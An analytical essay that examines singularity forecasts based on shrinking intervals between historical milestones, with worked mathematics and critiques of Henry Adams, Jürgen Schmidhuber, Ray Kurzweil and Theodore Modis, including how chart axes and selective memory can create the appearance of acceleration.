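# When would a technological singularity arrive? Forecasts from the history of technological change

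## What is claimed, and the arithmetic of shrinking intervals

A technological singularity is a supposed future time when technological change becomes too fast for people to follow or predict. Those who expect one argue from progress in artificial intelligence, from the long record of past inventions, or from both. The argument from past inventions relies on a list of milestones and the intervals between them. Milestones are events that an author counts as major turning points, such as agriculture, writing or the Internet.

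Those intervals have shrunk a great deal. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil gives the argument in nearly its simplest form in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). He writes that the first technological steps (sharp edges, fire, the wheel) took tens of thousands of years, a major shift around the year 1000 took a century or two, and by 2001 such shifts took only a few years. If the intervals keep shrinking, they will soon be close to zero, and milestones will arrive more or less continuously.

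Shrinking gaps are compatible with a singularity in a few decades, in the thirty-fifth century, or never, so they don't by themselves show that one will come soon. The answer depends on the rule by which the gaps shrink and on what counts as a singularity, which writers on the subject have never settled.

### Where the word came from, and three things it means

The word "singularity" entered the subject in Ulam's (1958) obituary of a fellow mathematician, *John von Neumann 1903-1957*. Ulam mentioned in passing a conversation about the "ever accelerating progress of technology", which he wrote seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form. He did not date the conversation, and his sentence about it contains no forecast and does not mention computers.

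In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, though later writers usually date it to 1965), the British statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that could far surpass any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion". Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century, but nobody did.

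Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, applied the word "singularity" to Good's intelligence explosion. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he called superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity and remarked that von Neumann still seemed to be thinking of normal progress. Vinge said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, a range with a few years left. His usage became common, and the philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, treats the word as a common name for Good's explosion.

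*An overview of models of technological singularity*, Sandberg's 2010 survey, lists nine meanings of "singularity" in the literature. Three of them need to be distinguished when forecasting dates.

**Infinite growth** means that progress in some domain becomes infinite at a definite time. Sandberg lists this meaning but adds that few people, if any, find it plausible, with the possible exception of the physicist Frank Tipler, whose theory has an infinite amount of information at the end of a collapsing universe. When Sandberg sorts the literature into its main groups, he uses "accelerating change" instead of infinite growth. Infinite growth still matters because several well-known forecasts use formulas that become infinite on a particular date, whether or not the forecasters expect that to happen.

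An **intelligence explosion** is Good's feedback loop. It requires a machine good enough at designing machines, which could arrive whether or not history has been speeding up.

In one sense, the singularity is a horizon of prediction. Change becomes so rapid, or the minds driving it so superior, that people today cannot foresee what follows. Vinge writes of a point where "our models must be discarded". Kurzweil, however, thinks people can already say meaningful things about life after the singularity.

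Evidence for one of these often doesn't support another. Sandberg doubts that a record of past milestones can support or refute either an intelligence explosion or a prediction horizon, because the record only bears on a large process that is already under way. Ihor Kendiukhov (2020) makes a related distinction in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*. His "weak" singularity happens when machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence, and steady linear progress would be enough to reach it. In his "strong" singularity, machine intelligence approaches infinity in finite time, which requires a very particular kind of growth.

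Writers easily slip from one meaning to another. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) explains that the name comes from the point where a mathematical function breaks down, usually because it goes to infinity, and then describes Kurzweil's case as an exponential trend, which has no such point. Kurzweil concedes that growth rates in his account "remain finite, albeit extraordinarily large", and only look infinite from our current perspective.

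### Three answers to "when?"

Kurzweil, who names 2045, is the best-known holder of the view that a singularity is decades away.

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves wrote in 2011 that a singularity might one day occur but would be "a very long time coming" (quoted on the web page *Existential risk from AI*). According to *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, a summary by the forecasting project AI Impacts, they argued that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware. The software would require a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, a way to duplicate brains, or something equivalent to a brain built from scratch, and they thought the scientific understanding was unlikely to come by 2045. *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), a post on Andrew Sullivan's blog The Dish, quotes the most general part of their case, a "complexity brake" that makes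 the brain harder to understand the more researchers learn about it. The argument about brain science has held up poorly, since the language models of the 2020s owe little to that field. The complexity brake has held up better, and the mathematics below includes it.

The third answer is "never". The physicist Theodore Modis, who represents this view, fits an S-shaped curve to the history and expects future milestones to come further apart.

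All three accept that change sped up in the past. What they disagree about is the curve.

### Intervals that add up to a date

Suppose successive milestones came 800, 400, 200 and 100 years apart, each interval half the one before. If the pattern holds, the next intervals last 50, 25 and 12.5 years, and so on without end, but all these later intervals together add up to 100 years.

In general, let the last interval be L and let each interval be r times the one before it, with r less than 1. The time left is

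S = Lr + Lr² + Lr³ + …

Everything after the first term is just r times the whole sum, so S = Lr + rS, and therefore

S = L × r/(1 − r).

With L = 100 and r = ½, this gives 100 years. Infinitely many milestones fall before that date, and the formula can't be used to predict anything after it.

The time left depends heavily on r. If the last interval was 100 years and each interval is three quarters as long as the one before, 300 years remain. If r is nine tenths, 900 years remain. If r is exactly 1, the intervals don't shrink and there is no date. An author with half a dozen milestones, each of which might reasonably move by a century or be replaced by another event, will have difficulty telling three quarters from nine tenths, even though the two forecasts differ by 600 years.

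The astronomer Gerald Hawkins actually made a forecast this way. He called fundamental shifts in human outlook "mindsteps" and, as Sandberg reports, dated the nth of them with

Mₙ = −30,629 + 98,048 × (¼ + ¼² + … + ¼ⁿ).

Here r is one quarter. The formula puts mindsteps at about 1543 and 1926, an interval of 383 years, so the time left after 1926 is 383 × ⅓, or about 128 years, and the series ends in 2053. Sandberg notes that the formula rests on five data points. It also predicts a mindstep in 2021. Because the formula gives only dates and doesn't specify what each mindstep consists of, it's hard to say whether that one happened, though a sympathetic reader might count the chatbots that reached the public in late 2022.

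### A rate that doubles on schedule

In the example just given, the intervals halve with every milestone. Kurzweil's 2001 essay uses a similar-sounding rule, that the time a major shift takes halves every decade. Only the first rule gives a date. Under that rule the halvings come faster and faster because the milestones do, whereas under Kurzweil's the next halving is always ten years off.

It helps here to switch from intervals to the milestone rate, which is one divided by the interval. One milestone every 50 years is a rate of 0.02 a year. A rate that doubles every D years is growing exponentially:

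rate = R₀ × 2^(t/D),

where R₀ is the rate today and t is the number of years from now. Put in any t you like and the result is a finite number, so an exponential has no end date. Anyone who wants a date from it has to choose a threshold, a rate at which to call change "effectively continuous". The time needed to reach a threshold rate R₁ is then

t = D × log₂(R₁/R₀).

If the threshold is one milestone a day and the present rate is one every 50 years, the rate must rise about 18,000-fold, which takes a little over 14 doublings. The threshold is about 1,400 years away if the rate doubles every century, or about 140 years away if it doubles every decade.

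Technological change can accelerate exponentially without producing anything like a singularity for a thousand years. "Exponential" is often used as though it meant "imminent". Kendiukhov says the exponential growth of AI "tells close to nothing" about when a singularity will come, because the gap still to be closed could be any size.

The choice of threshold affects the answer less than it might seem. Requiring a thousand times as many milestones adds only about ten doublings, or 1,000 years on the slow schedule and 100 on the fast one. An error in the doubling time matters much more, because it multiplies the whole answer.

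Kurzweil's most quoted number comes from this kind of sum. He expects the rate of progress to double every decade, which would give the twenty-first century about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2000. One can get roughly this figure by crediting each decade with the rate it reaches at its end: 20 years of progress for the first decade, 40 for the second, and so on up to 10,240 for the tenth, which adds up to 20,460. Both this total and the one for a smoothly growing rate, about 14,800, are finite.

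He goes further and claims "double" exponential growth, in which the doubling time shrinks. He found that speed per dollar across 49 calculators and computers doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by 2001. A true double exponential grows very fast, but it too stays finite at every date.

### The hyperbola

To get an end date out of a smooth curve one needs something steeper, and the usual choice is a hyperbola:

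rate = C/(t* − t).

Here t* is the end date and C is a constant. As t approaches t*, the denominator goes to zero and the rate goes to infinity. This is called a finite-time singularity, and the formula has one whether or not it describes the world. The rate always doubles in half the time remaining, so with 200 years to go it doubles in 100 years, then in 50, then in 25. This is the earlier halving series as a smooth curve.

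If a hyperbola and an exponential both have a rate of one milestone per 50 years today, and both rates double over the coming century, then the hyperbola's t* is 200 years from now and its C is 4.

| Time | Interval, exponential | Interval, hyperbola |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years ago | 51,200 years | 300 years |
| 200 years ago | 200 years | 100 years |
| Today | 50 years | 50 years |
| In 100 years | 25 years | 25 years |
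| In 199 years | 12.6 years | 3 months |
| In about 1,400 years | 1 day | no value |

Two forecasters could agree about the present and the next hundred years but differ by 1,200 years on the date of the singularity. On the hyperbola, the choice of threshold barely changes the date, because milestones come once a day when four days are left and once an hour when four hours are left. The curves do differ sharply in the distant past, which is why people who fit hyperbolas like very long records.

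Why would anything grow like this? Sandberg discusses a general growth law for knowledge,

X′ = gX^φ,

where X is the amount already there, X′ is the speed at which it grows, and g is a constant. Everything hangs on the exponent φ (phi). At φ = 1 the growth is exponential. Above 1, each addition makes further additions so much easier that X reaches infinity at a finite date; φ = 2 gives the hyperbola. Below 1, growth continues but never keeps up with an exponential. Allen and Greaves's complexity brake amounts to a reason for thinking φ is low. The consequences can be drastic: if the milestone rate itself followed this law with φ = ½, starting from nothing 10,000 years ago and reaching one per 50 years today, the day of daily milestones would be more than a million years off. And the rate would still have been rising all along.

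A small change in the growth law can determine whether it gives an end date. Sandberg reviews variants that the roboticist Hans Moravec worked through. If X′ = (1 + log X)·X, growth is double exponential and never ends. If the logarithm is squared, X reaches infinity at a finite time. No list of milestones is nearly good enough to distinguish between these two laws.

Some economists treat an infinite result as proof that the model is wrong. Sandberg quotes Hendrik Hakenes and Andreas Irmen, who hold that infinite knowledge in finite time is impossible and so accept only the exponential case. His reply that a formula can fit well for a long time and still break down at one point seems right to me as far as it goes, and Newton's theory of gravity is an example.

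The end date is then the latest time by which the pattern of growth must have changed. The formula is equally consistent with a change to collapse or to triumph.

The rule can also change midway. In Kendiukhov's model, which expresses Good's explosion in algebra, human engineers improve AI at a steady exponential pace until it is as capable as they are. The AI then takes over the engineering, and φ jumps from 1 to 2. He assumes for illustration that AI starts at a hundredth of human level and doubles every 18 months. It reaches human level after about ten years and infinity roughly two years later. During the first ten years the data would show ordinary exponential growth with no sign of the end date, so a smooth historical trend cannot rule out an explosion.

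### The S-curve

Logistic growth starts like an exponential and then runs into a ceiling. Sandberg writes it as

X′ = r(K − X)X,

where X is knowledge, K is the most that anyone could ever know, and r is now a growth constant and no longer the ratio of intervals. While X is small, K − X is nearly K and growth is nearly exponential. Growth is fastest at the midpoint, where X is half of K, and after that it slows. If milestones track additions to knowledge, their intervals shrink up to the midpoint and then lengthen again, in mirror image.

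The ceiling is very hard to detect early on. When X has reached a tenth of K, an exponential fitted to the earliest growth is only 11 per cent too high, and historical data on "major turning points" are not precise enough to reveal a gap that small. At the midpoint the exponential is too high by a factor of two, but by then growth has peaked and is about to slow.

Vinge wrote in 1993 that if there were to be no singularity, hardware performance might begin to level off in the early 2000s because designers could not automate their own complex work. The result would be a golden age and also an end of progress.

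When one technology follows an S-curve, that does not show that technology as a whole will level off. Kurzweil agrees that each method exhausts its potential, but argues that a new method then takes over, so that a chain of S-curves adds up to an exponential. His argument depends on there always being another method, and past growth cannot show whether there will be.

### Reading the graphs

Most of these forecasts come with a chart, and the axes do a lot of the persuading.

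On a linear plot, where equal distances stand for equal amounts, an exponential looks flat for a long time and then rises steeply. The position of the bend depends on the range plotted. If the plot ends a century earlier and the vertical axis is rescaled, the same bend appears a century earlier. An exponential therefore has no "knee of the curve", the point beyond which Kurzweil, in *Reinventing humanity*, says growth turns explosive.

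A semi-logarithmic plot has a linear time axis and a vertical axis on which each equal step multiplies the value by the same factor, such as ten. An exponential appears as a straight line whose slope gives the doubling time. A logistic curve starts straight and then flattens. A hyperbola bends upwards. An upward bend can be a sign of an approaching finite-time singularity, as Kendiukhov suggests, but a double exponential also bends upwards, and it stays finite at every date.

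On a log-log plot, equal steps along either axis multiply the value by the same factor. Plotting each interval this way against the time left until t* turns a hyperbola into a straight line. In the series of 800, 400, 200 and 100 years, the intervals began 1,600, 800, 400 and 200 years before the end date. Each interval is half the time that remained when it began, so the points fall exactly on a straight line.

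One has to choose t* before drawing the chart. The present in this example is 100 years before t*, so if we measure time back from the present instead, the same intervals began 1,500, 700, 300 and 100 years ago, and the line bends. Conversely, if intervals plotted against years before the present fall on a straight line with a slope of one, the hyperbola they trace ends on the date the author drew the chart.

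## Forecasts from a fixed rule: Henry Adams in 1909 and Jürgen Schmidhuber in 2006

The simplest way to forecast a date from shrinking intervals is to choose a rule for how they shrink and extend it into the future. Two writers did this with very little data. In 1909 the American historian Henry Adams took each interval to be the square root of the one before, and in 2006 the German computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber took each to be half the one before.

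### Adams's square roots

Adams dated his essay "The Rule of Phase Applied to History" 1 January 1909. It appeared posthumously in his book *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma* (1919), edited by his brother Brooks.

Adams took the idea from chemistry, where the American physicist Willard Gibbs had worked out a rule for the phases of a substance, such as ice, water and steam, which change abruptly into one another at certain temperatures and pressures. Adams treated human thought as a substance that passes through phases. He called everything up to about 1600 the Religious Phase, in which people explained nature by unseen powers rather like themselves. Galileo, Bacon and Descartes began the Mechanical Phase. An Electric Phase would follow, and then an Ethereal Phase, named after the invisible medium that physicists of the time thought filled space and carried light.

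Adams needed a law of acceleration to date the phases. He first tried gravity, using the comet of 1843, which fell towards the sun, swung round it within hours and flew off. On that model, human thought had already passed its closest approach and would soon slow down. The comet also gained speed far too gradually to match the growth of the power at society's disposal. Adams reckoned that this power, measured in horsepower, calories or volts, had grown a thousandfold between 1800 and 1900, which is ten doublings.

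So Adams borrowed what he called the "law of squares" from electricity. He supposed that the average speed of thought in each phase is the square of the speed in the phase before, with 6, 36 and 1,296 as sample values. Each phase lasts the square root of the previous phase's length. In physics, the inverse-square law describes how a force weakens with distance. Adams gives no reason why anything similar should govern the length of a historical period, except that the nineteenth century's growth curve reminded him of it.

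Adams dated the Mechanical Phase from 1600 to 1900. He squared its length, 300 years, to get 90,000 years for the preceding Religious Phase. The square root of 300 is 17.3 (he wrote about 17½), so the Electric Phase that followed would end in 1917. The square root of 17.5 is a little over 4, so the Ethereal Phase would end in 1921 and bring thought "to the limit of its possibilities".

Only one of these four lengths came from history. Adams got the 90,000 years from the rule, so that figure can't be used to test the rule, even though it is close to the hundred thousand years that, according to him, most anthropologists wanted for the origin of human thought.

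The 300-year length of the Mechanical Phase was itself uncertain. Adams considered the objection that the phase might need another fifty or a hundred years, but thought this would make little difference. If it lasts until 2000, the next two phases take 20 years and about 4½, and the limit comes in about 2025, the alternative date he gives. This moves the end by 104 years, though it hardly changes the lengths of the later phases. He also allowed that a physicist might close the Mechanical Phase around 1870, when the dynamo came into use. He didn't work this case out, but the later phases would last about 16 and 4 years, and thought would have reached its limit around 1890, nearly two decades before he wrote the essay.

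Adams was vague about what would happen at the limit. Thought might settle into a long stationary period, or people might gain control of "cosmic forces on a cosmic scale", with results as startling as water turning to steam. Neither happened in 1921. Physics did not become ethereal either, because Einstein's theory of relativity did not require an ether and physicists gradually gave it up. His alternative date has also passed, and no stationary period has begun.

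It seems fair to take Adams's forecast as a speculation that he half believed. He offered the calculation "merely for the amusement of guessing" and left the true formula to the physicists. His brother Brooks recalled that Henry loved startling people with paradoxes, but insisted that Henry was serious about his philosophy. The historian Burich (1987) attributes part of the confusion over Adams's use of physics in history to this love of paradox. Adams's arithmetic also has a fault that choosing different dates would not fix.

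### The square root of a year

The square root of 300 is about 17.3, but it doesn't follow that a phase of 300 years should lead to one of 17.3 years. Three hundred years is also 3,600 months. The square root of 3,600 is 60, and 60 months is five years. Here is Adams's rule in four different units, each time with a Mechanical Phase from 1600 to 1900:

| Unit | Religious Phase | Electric Phase | Ethereal Phase | Thought reaches its limit |
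|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centuries | 900 years | 173 years | 132 years | 2205 |
| Years | 90,000 years | 17 years | 4 years | 1921 |
| Months | 1.08 million years | 5 years | 8 months | 1905 |
| Days | 33 million years | 11 months | 18 days | 1900 |

Nothing in the history of thought makes years a better unit than months. To keep his dates, Adams would have to claim that intellectual progress depends on the time the Earth takes to go round the sun. A rule that halves each interval doesn't have this problem, because half of 300 years is the same length of time as half of 3,600 months.

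The rule doesn't lead to an end date. If one keeps taking square roots after the Ethereal Phase, the next phases last about 2.0, 1.4, 1.2 and 1.1 years. Their lengths approach one year but never fall below it, so new phases would arrive about once a year forever. The limit falls in 1921 only because Adams stopped at the Ethereal Phase. Earlier in the essay, he lists two more physical phases beyond the ether, which he calls space and "hyper-space".

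### Schmidhuber's halvings

Schmidhuber made his name with neural networks, computer programs loosely modelled on the brain that learn from examples. His forecast began as a remark about computing. Schmidhuber (2003), in *The New AI*, picked out four great moments in the field:

- 1623: Wilhelm Schickard builds the first mechanical calculator.
- 1834–1840: Charles Babbage conceives a programmable computer.
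- 1931–1941: Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing work out the limits of computation, and Konrad Zuse builds the first working programmable computer.
- 1990: Tim Berners-Lee creates the World Wide Web.

The gaps are roughly two centuries, one century and half a century. The next should be a quarter of a century, which puts another breakthrough in 2015. Because each gap is half the one before, the gaps after 1990 add up to 50 years, the length of the last gap before it, and the series converges in 2040. Schmidhuber called this date the Omega point, a term he took from the Jesuit thinker Pierre Teilhard de Chardin. He also called the exercise a "very naive and speculative guess driven by wishful thinking".

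Schmidhuber's pattern depends on what he leaves out. Between 1941 and 1990, engineers replaced relays with tubes, tubes with transistors, and single transistors with chips that held great numbers of them. He treats all this as predictable, incremental progress. If the transistor of the late 1940s counts as a breakthrough, the gap after 1941 is less than ten years instead of the fifty that the pattern requires.

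In 2006 Schmidhuber, in *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, extended the series to the whole of human history and gave the convergence as somewhere between 2030 and 2040. For the long list he fixed Omega at 2040 and counted backwards in lifetimes of 80 years. One group of great events falls 2⁹, or 512, lifetimes before Omega, the next falls 256 lifetimes before it, and so on. A companion paper, Schmidhuber's *2006* (2006), supplies the two future entries. With the lifetimes converted into dates, the list looks like this:

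| Lifetimes before 2040 | Date | Events |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 38,900 BC | Modern humans start to spread from Africa |
| 256 | 18,400 BC | Bow and arrow |
| 128 | 8200 BC | Agriculture, permanent settlements |
| 64 | 3100 BC | Writing, Sumer and Egypt |
| 32 | 520 BC | Greek science, philosophy and democracy; major Asian religions |
| 16 | AD 760 | Printing in China, spread of Islamic science |
| 8 | 1400 | Mongol Empire, guns, voyages of exploration, European printing, Reformation |
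| 4 | 1720 | Enlightenment, steam engines, first flying machines |
| 2 | 1880 | Combustion engines, cheap electricity, germ theory, evolution |
| 1 | 1960 | Commercial computers, spacecraft, structure of DNA |
| ½ | 2000 | Personal computers and the Web |
| ¼ | 2020 | Many computers with more raw power than a brain |
| ⅛ | 2030 | Perhaps machines that keep improving themselves |

Schmidhuber gives each date an error bar of "not much more than 10 percent". He presumably means 10 per cent of the time between that date and 2040, which allows about a thousand years either way for agriculture and eight for the computers and spacecraft of 1960.

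Several events still fall outside their error bars. The entry for 1400 has an error bar of 64 years, but the Mongol Empire was at its largest in the late thirteenth century, more than a hundred years before that date, and the Reformation began more than a hundred years after it. The entry for 1720 has an error bar of 32 years, but the first balloon flights came some 60 years later, in 1783. The Web is the most awkward case. The computing series works only if the Web arrives in 1990, but the lifetimes series places it in an entry for 2000 with an error bar of four years.

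The hits are also less impressive than they look. On a scale where every halving of the time to Omega takes up the same space, windows of plus or minus 10 per cent cover 29 per cent of the past, so an event picked at random has almost a three in ten chance of landing in one. A historian with half a dozen candidate events for each period will nearly always find one that fits.

Schmidhuber's list spans 40,000 years, but the early entries do almost nothing to narrow the forecast. If he had set Omega at 2140, his first six dates would still have fallen within their error bars, because even the latest of them, AD 760, has 128 years of leeway. The precision comes from the recent entries, especially those for 1880, 1960 and 2000, whose importance is also the hardest to judge.

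### What should have happened by 2015

Schmidhuber said in 2003 that the upheaval of 2015, "if any", would involve universal learning algorithms and methods resembling his Gödel machine, a design for a program that rewrites its own code whenever it finds a proof that the change will make it perform better. This prediction was specific enough to test, and it was mostly wrong. The celebrated advances in AI during the 2010s came from neural networks that learned from large amounts of data and didn't prove anything about their own code.

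A more generous assessment could reasonably count the rise of neural networks as the upheaval near 2015. They were Schmidhuber's own field, and his 2006 papers recommended them as the most promising practical route. Schmidhuber (2012) reported that they were already matching people in difficult pattern-recognition contests. But Schmidhuber had proposed no measure of importance that could settle whether their rise ranked with the Web at that point. A proper test would have needed such a measure in advance, along with a range of dates and an impartial judge.

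The second series puts the same step at 2020, which made the forecast even less likely to fail. Under the 10 per cent rule, the window for the first date runs from mid-2012 to mid-2017 and the window for the second from 2018 to 2022, so together they cover almost a decade. The forecast could have failed only if computing had produced nothing that looked like a breakthrough in all that time, which was never likely.

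Suppose instead that the next breakthrough came late. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, the physicist Modis (2025) counts the emergence of AI as a milestone as important as the Internet and dates it to 2023. The gap after the Web is then 33 years instead of 25. If later gaps go back to halving, the series ends in 2056. If each later gap shrinks only by the same proportion as this one did, from 50 years to 33, the series ends in about 2087. An eight-year delay in one milestone therefore delays the Omega point by 16 to 47 years.

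The hardware forecasts are easier to check. In 2006 Schmidhuber estimated that the best supercomputers had about 1 per cent of the raw power of a human brain, and assumed that computers would get about a thousand times faster each decade. By 2012 he gave a factor between 100 and 1,000. His later Scientific American article, *Falling Walls*, describes computers as getting ten times faster per dollar every five years, or a hundred times per decade.

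The slower pace barely affects the 2015 date, because a hundredfold gain takes ten years instead of seven, but it greatly delays the later one. Schmidhuber expected a single machine to approach the combined power of all human brains between 2030 and 2040. At a hundredfold per decade, going from one brain to eight billion takes almost fifty years, so the machine would arrive in the mid-2060s. All of these dates depend on a rough guess at how much a brain can compute.

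### Perhaps it is only memory

Schmidhuber himself raised the best objection to his list. He wrote that he was born in 1963 and would very much like to witness the Omega point, so he might be noticing the patterns that suited him and ignoring the rest. He then imagined a historian in 1525. Printing with movable type had reached Europe around 1444, Columbus found America 48 years later, and the Reformation began about 24 years after that. The historian would expect the next gaps to be 12 years, 6 years and so on, and history to converge around 1540.

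The imaginary historian's mistake may be a general one. Schmidhuber suggests that people, and the history books of whole societies, give the same amount of space to longer and longer stretches of the past. The period between four and eight lifetimes ago gets about as much space as the period between two and four lifetimes ago, though it is twice as long. He also mentions a harsher kind of forgetting, in which the space for everything older than a given age is inversely proportional to that age. The period between four and eight lifetimes ago then gets only half as much space as the period between two and four.

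Even the milder kind can make a steady pace look like acceleration. Suppose great events have always happened once every ten years, and a historian writes a book with room for one event per chapter. The last chapter covers the past 80 years, and the one before it covers the previous 80. Going further back, the chapters cover 160 years, then 320, and so on to prehistory. Anyone who reads the book from the beginning will find the events coming faster and faster, with each gap about half the one before, though the actual pace never changed. The gaps follow a hyperbola that ends on the day the historian finished writing.

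Schmidhuber's list of events is too loose to show whether memory produces the whole pattern. If it does, the end date should be the author's own present, whereas his Omega lay 34 years in his future. But other events closely fit the same halving rule with an end date of 2006, the year he wrote the paper. Newton's *Principia* (1687) came 319 years before 2006, the first American telegraph line (1844) 162 years, quantum mechanics (the mid-1920s) about 80 years, and the Moon landing (1969) 37 years. The rule calls for 320, 160, 80 and 40.

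Adams is nearly a real example of the historian of 1525. He thought a later generation might see 1900 as the sharpest change of direction ever in human thought. That was a natural belief in 1909, soon after the discovery of radium. Schmidhuber's list, made about a century later, has no event at 1900.

Modis, who has worked with lists of milestones for more than two decades, has similarly admitted that the fading of older events from collective memory would be enough to explain the pattern in his milestones. He published this in a 2012 book, over what he describes as the editor's vehement objections. He recalls a woman telling him that he should have included Facebook because it was "just as important as the Internet". He asked whether Thomas Edison would have agreed, and whether anyone will know in a thousand years what Facebook was.

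Modis no longer thinks the problem is so serious. He argues that if one picks only a handful of the most important milestones, they should still seem important as time passes. His own curve also depends mainly on the six most recent milestones, from the Renaissance onwards, a period too short and too well documented for anyone to have forgotten a truly great event. This is a fair answer to the worry about forgetting, but it doesn't address the risk of overrating something new, as the woman who wanted Facebook on the list did. That risk is especially high for a curve that depends mainly on the latest milestones.

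A better reply uses quantities that people counted instead of milestones. Schmidhuber notes that the world's population grew from 1.6 billion to 6 billion during the twentieth century. If it had always grown at that rate, there would have been only two people in about AD 350, so growth must have been far slower for most of history. This conclusion doesn't depend on anyone's memory. Adams had the same kind of evidence in coal output, which he used to measure the acceleration that followed the steam engine. Estimates of world economic output also show a long-run speed-up.

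Memory therefore can't explain all of the speed-up, though it could still account for much of the crowding in any particular list. Censuses can't show how much, since they count people, not discoveries. A measured speed-up also need not continue until it reaches a singularity. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, finds a hyperbola in the record but interprets its end date as the point after which change slows down. Population may already have passed such a point. Schmidhuber's own list puts the peak of the population explosion around 1960, and the curve that Modis fits to the figures since 1950 grows fastest in 1997.

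## Ray Kurzweil's chart of the time between major events

Using lists of milestones by many authors can reduce the distortion caused by any one author's memory. Kurzweil did this in 2005 to support a general rule about evolution and technology that he had named the "law of accelerating returns" in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*.

### The law of accelerating returns

In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil explains the law as a feedback loop. Each stage of an evolutionary process produces more capable methods, which the next stage uses. DNA gave evolution a way to record what had worked, and computers help engineers design better computers. In a second loop, people spend more on developing a technology as it becomes more useful.

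He turns this into algebra only for computing. Let V be computing power per dollar and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumes that power is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge grows at a speed proportional to power:

V = aW and W′ = bV.

Together these give W′ = abW, which is ordinary exponential growth. He then lets spending on computers, N, grow exponentially as well, so that W′ = bNV. The growth rate of knowledge is now abN, which itself grows exponentially, and the result is a double exponential. (The solution printed in the essay contains a slip. Its exponent works out as t², which grows more slowly. The formula he fits to real computers is a true double exponential.)

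Kurzweil calls the first assumption conservative because in practice good ideas multiply each other's effects. But computing power in his model stays finite only because of this assumption. If power rose slightly faster than knowledge, say as W^1.1, the exponent φ in the growth law for knowledge would be 1.1, and computing power would become infinite at a definite date.

This algebra does not apply to the wheel, writing or the first mammals. Kurzweil relies on charts to support his claim that all of evolution follows the same law.

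### What the charts plot

Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, printed four of these charts on pages 17 to 20. The first two, titled "Countdown to Singularity", show events he chose himself. According to *Chart Countdown to Singularity*, a note on the book's website, the horizontal axis gives the time before the present and the vertical axis the time to the next event. The chart on page 17 has logarithmic scales on both axes, and the points form what Kurzweil calls "a reasonably straight line". The chart on page 18 shows the same events on linear scales, where almost all the points fall in one corner.

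The third chart combines fifteen lists of key events, and the fourth shows 28 milestones that Modis had made by averaging lists. Here are some of those 28, with the interval also given as a share of the milestone's age:

| Milestone | Years before present | Years to next milestone | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambrian explosion | 430 million | 220 million | 51% |
| *Homo sapiens* | 555,000 | 230,000 | 41% |
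| Agriculture | 19,200 | 8,200 | 43% |
| Wheel, writing | 4,907 | 2,470 | 50% |
| Industrial Revolution | 225 | 125 | 56% |
| Modern physics | 100 | 50 | 50% |

Each of the 27 intervals except the last is between a third and three quarters of the event's age. This makes the line straight, because if the interval is always about half the age, an event ten times as old has an interval ten times as long.

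Part of this follows from the way people make lists. The next event on a list has to come before the present, so the interval between an event and the next can never be longer than the event's age, and no point can lie above the diagonal. The 28 milestones also run from 15.5 billion years ago to 5 years ago in 27 steps, so on average each is about 45 per cent as old as the one before, and the interval between them is about 55 per cent of the earlier one's age. Any list of 28 events that runs from the Big Bang to the Internet has the same average. A compiler could still bunch the events together, but one who wants to cover cosmology, biology and history adequately will spread them out, so the points will fall close to a line.

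So the chart is weaker evidence of acceleration than it looks. Its 28 milestones also include events whose timing could not have resulted from feedback, such as an asteroid collision.

### Fifteen lists, but fewer than fifteen witnesses

Kurzweil expected critics to say he had picked events to fit his line. He answered that the fifteen lists came from many different observers and reference books, including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and that they all showed the same acceleration. The trend line is thicker where the lists disagree, which he attributed to noise.

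The data came from two articles by Modis, who was unhappy with how Kurzweil used them. In *The Singularity Myth*, Modis (2006) says he gathered fourteen sets of milestones and tried, without much success, to keep them independent. One set was his own guesswork. Another came from the biochemist Paul Boyer without dates, so Modis added them himself. The other twelve sets heavily influenced both of these sets. A further set was a class assignment that a biology professor posted online. Kurzweil's fifteenth set was Modis's average of thirteen of the others.

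Kurzweil's defenders have a good reply for the distant past, since twelve lists remain after removing Modis's two and Boyer's, and most of the people who wrote them were not arguing about acceleration. But most of the twelve stop long before modern times, some at the first humans. Only five of the original fifteen include a specific development from the past two centuries, and three of those are Boyer's and Modis's two. Only the lists by Sagan and the engineer Richard Coren are left to support the part of the chart that matters most to a forecast.

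Sagan's list is poor evidence about the pace of major events because its spacing follows the calendar he used. He compressed the history of the universe into a single year, in which a day stands for about 41 million years and a second for about 475 years. The list has nine intervals in a row of exactly 40 million years, starting at the Cambrian period, which is roughly one entry per day of his calendar. It also has ten in a row of 400 to 500 years, from the first dynasties of Sumer and Egypt to the present, which is roughly one entry per second, so it shows no acceleration within recorded history.

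A list from a 1991 symposium on the history of life has a similar pattern, with an entry roughly every 100 million years from the first animals without backbones to the first humans. The thick band on the combined chart hides these level stretches. But they are not random noise, and averaging them with other lists doesn't make them evidence for a smooth speed-up.

Boyer's list also had two entries for the future. In the first, human activity devastates other species and the environment, and in the second, humans disappear. Neither could appear on Kurzweil's chart, because its time axis cannot go past the present.

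### Kevin Drum extends the line

Kurzweil's list of events stopped about thirty years before the book came out. Kevin Drum, a blogger at the *Washington Monthly* who agreed with Kurzweil that intelligent machines were coming, extended the chart's trend line to the month before he wrote. He found that major inventions should by then have been arriving about a week apart. They weren't, and he asked why the singularity was still forty years away when the chart implied it was imminent.

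The chart's axes make any straight line with a slope of one end at the present. If each interval is about half the age of the event that starts it, an event two weeks old should have been followed by another one week later, no matter when the chart is drawn.

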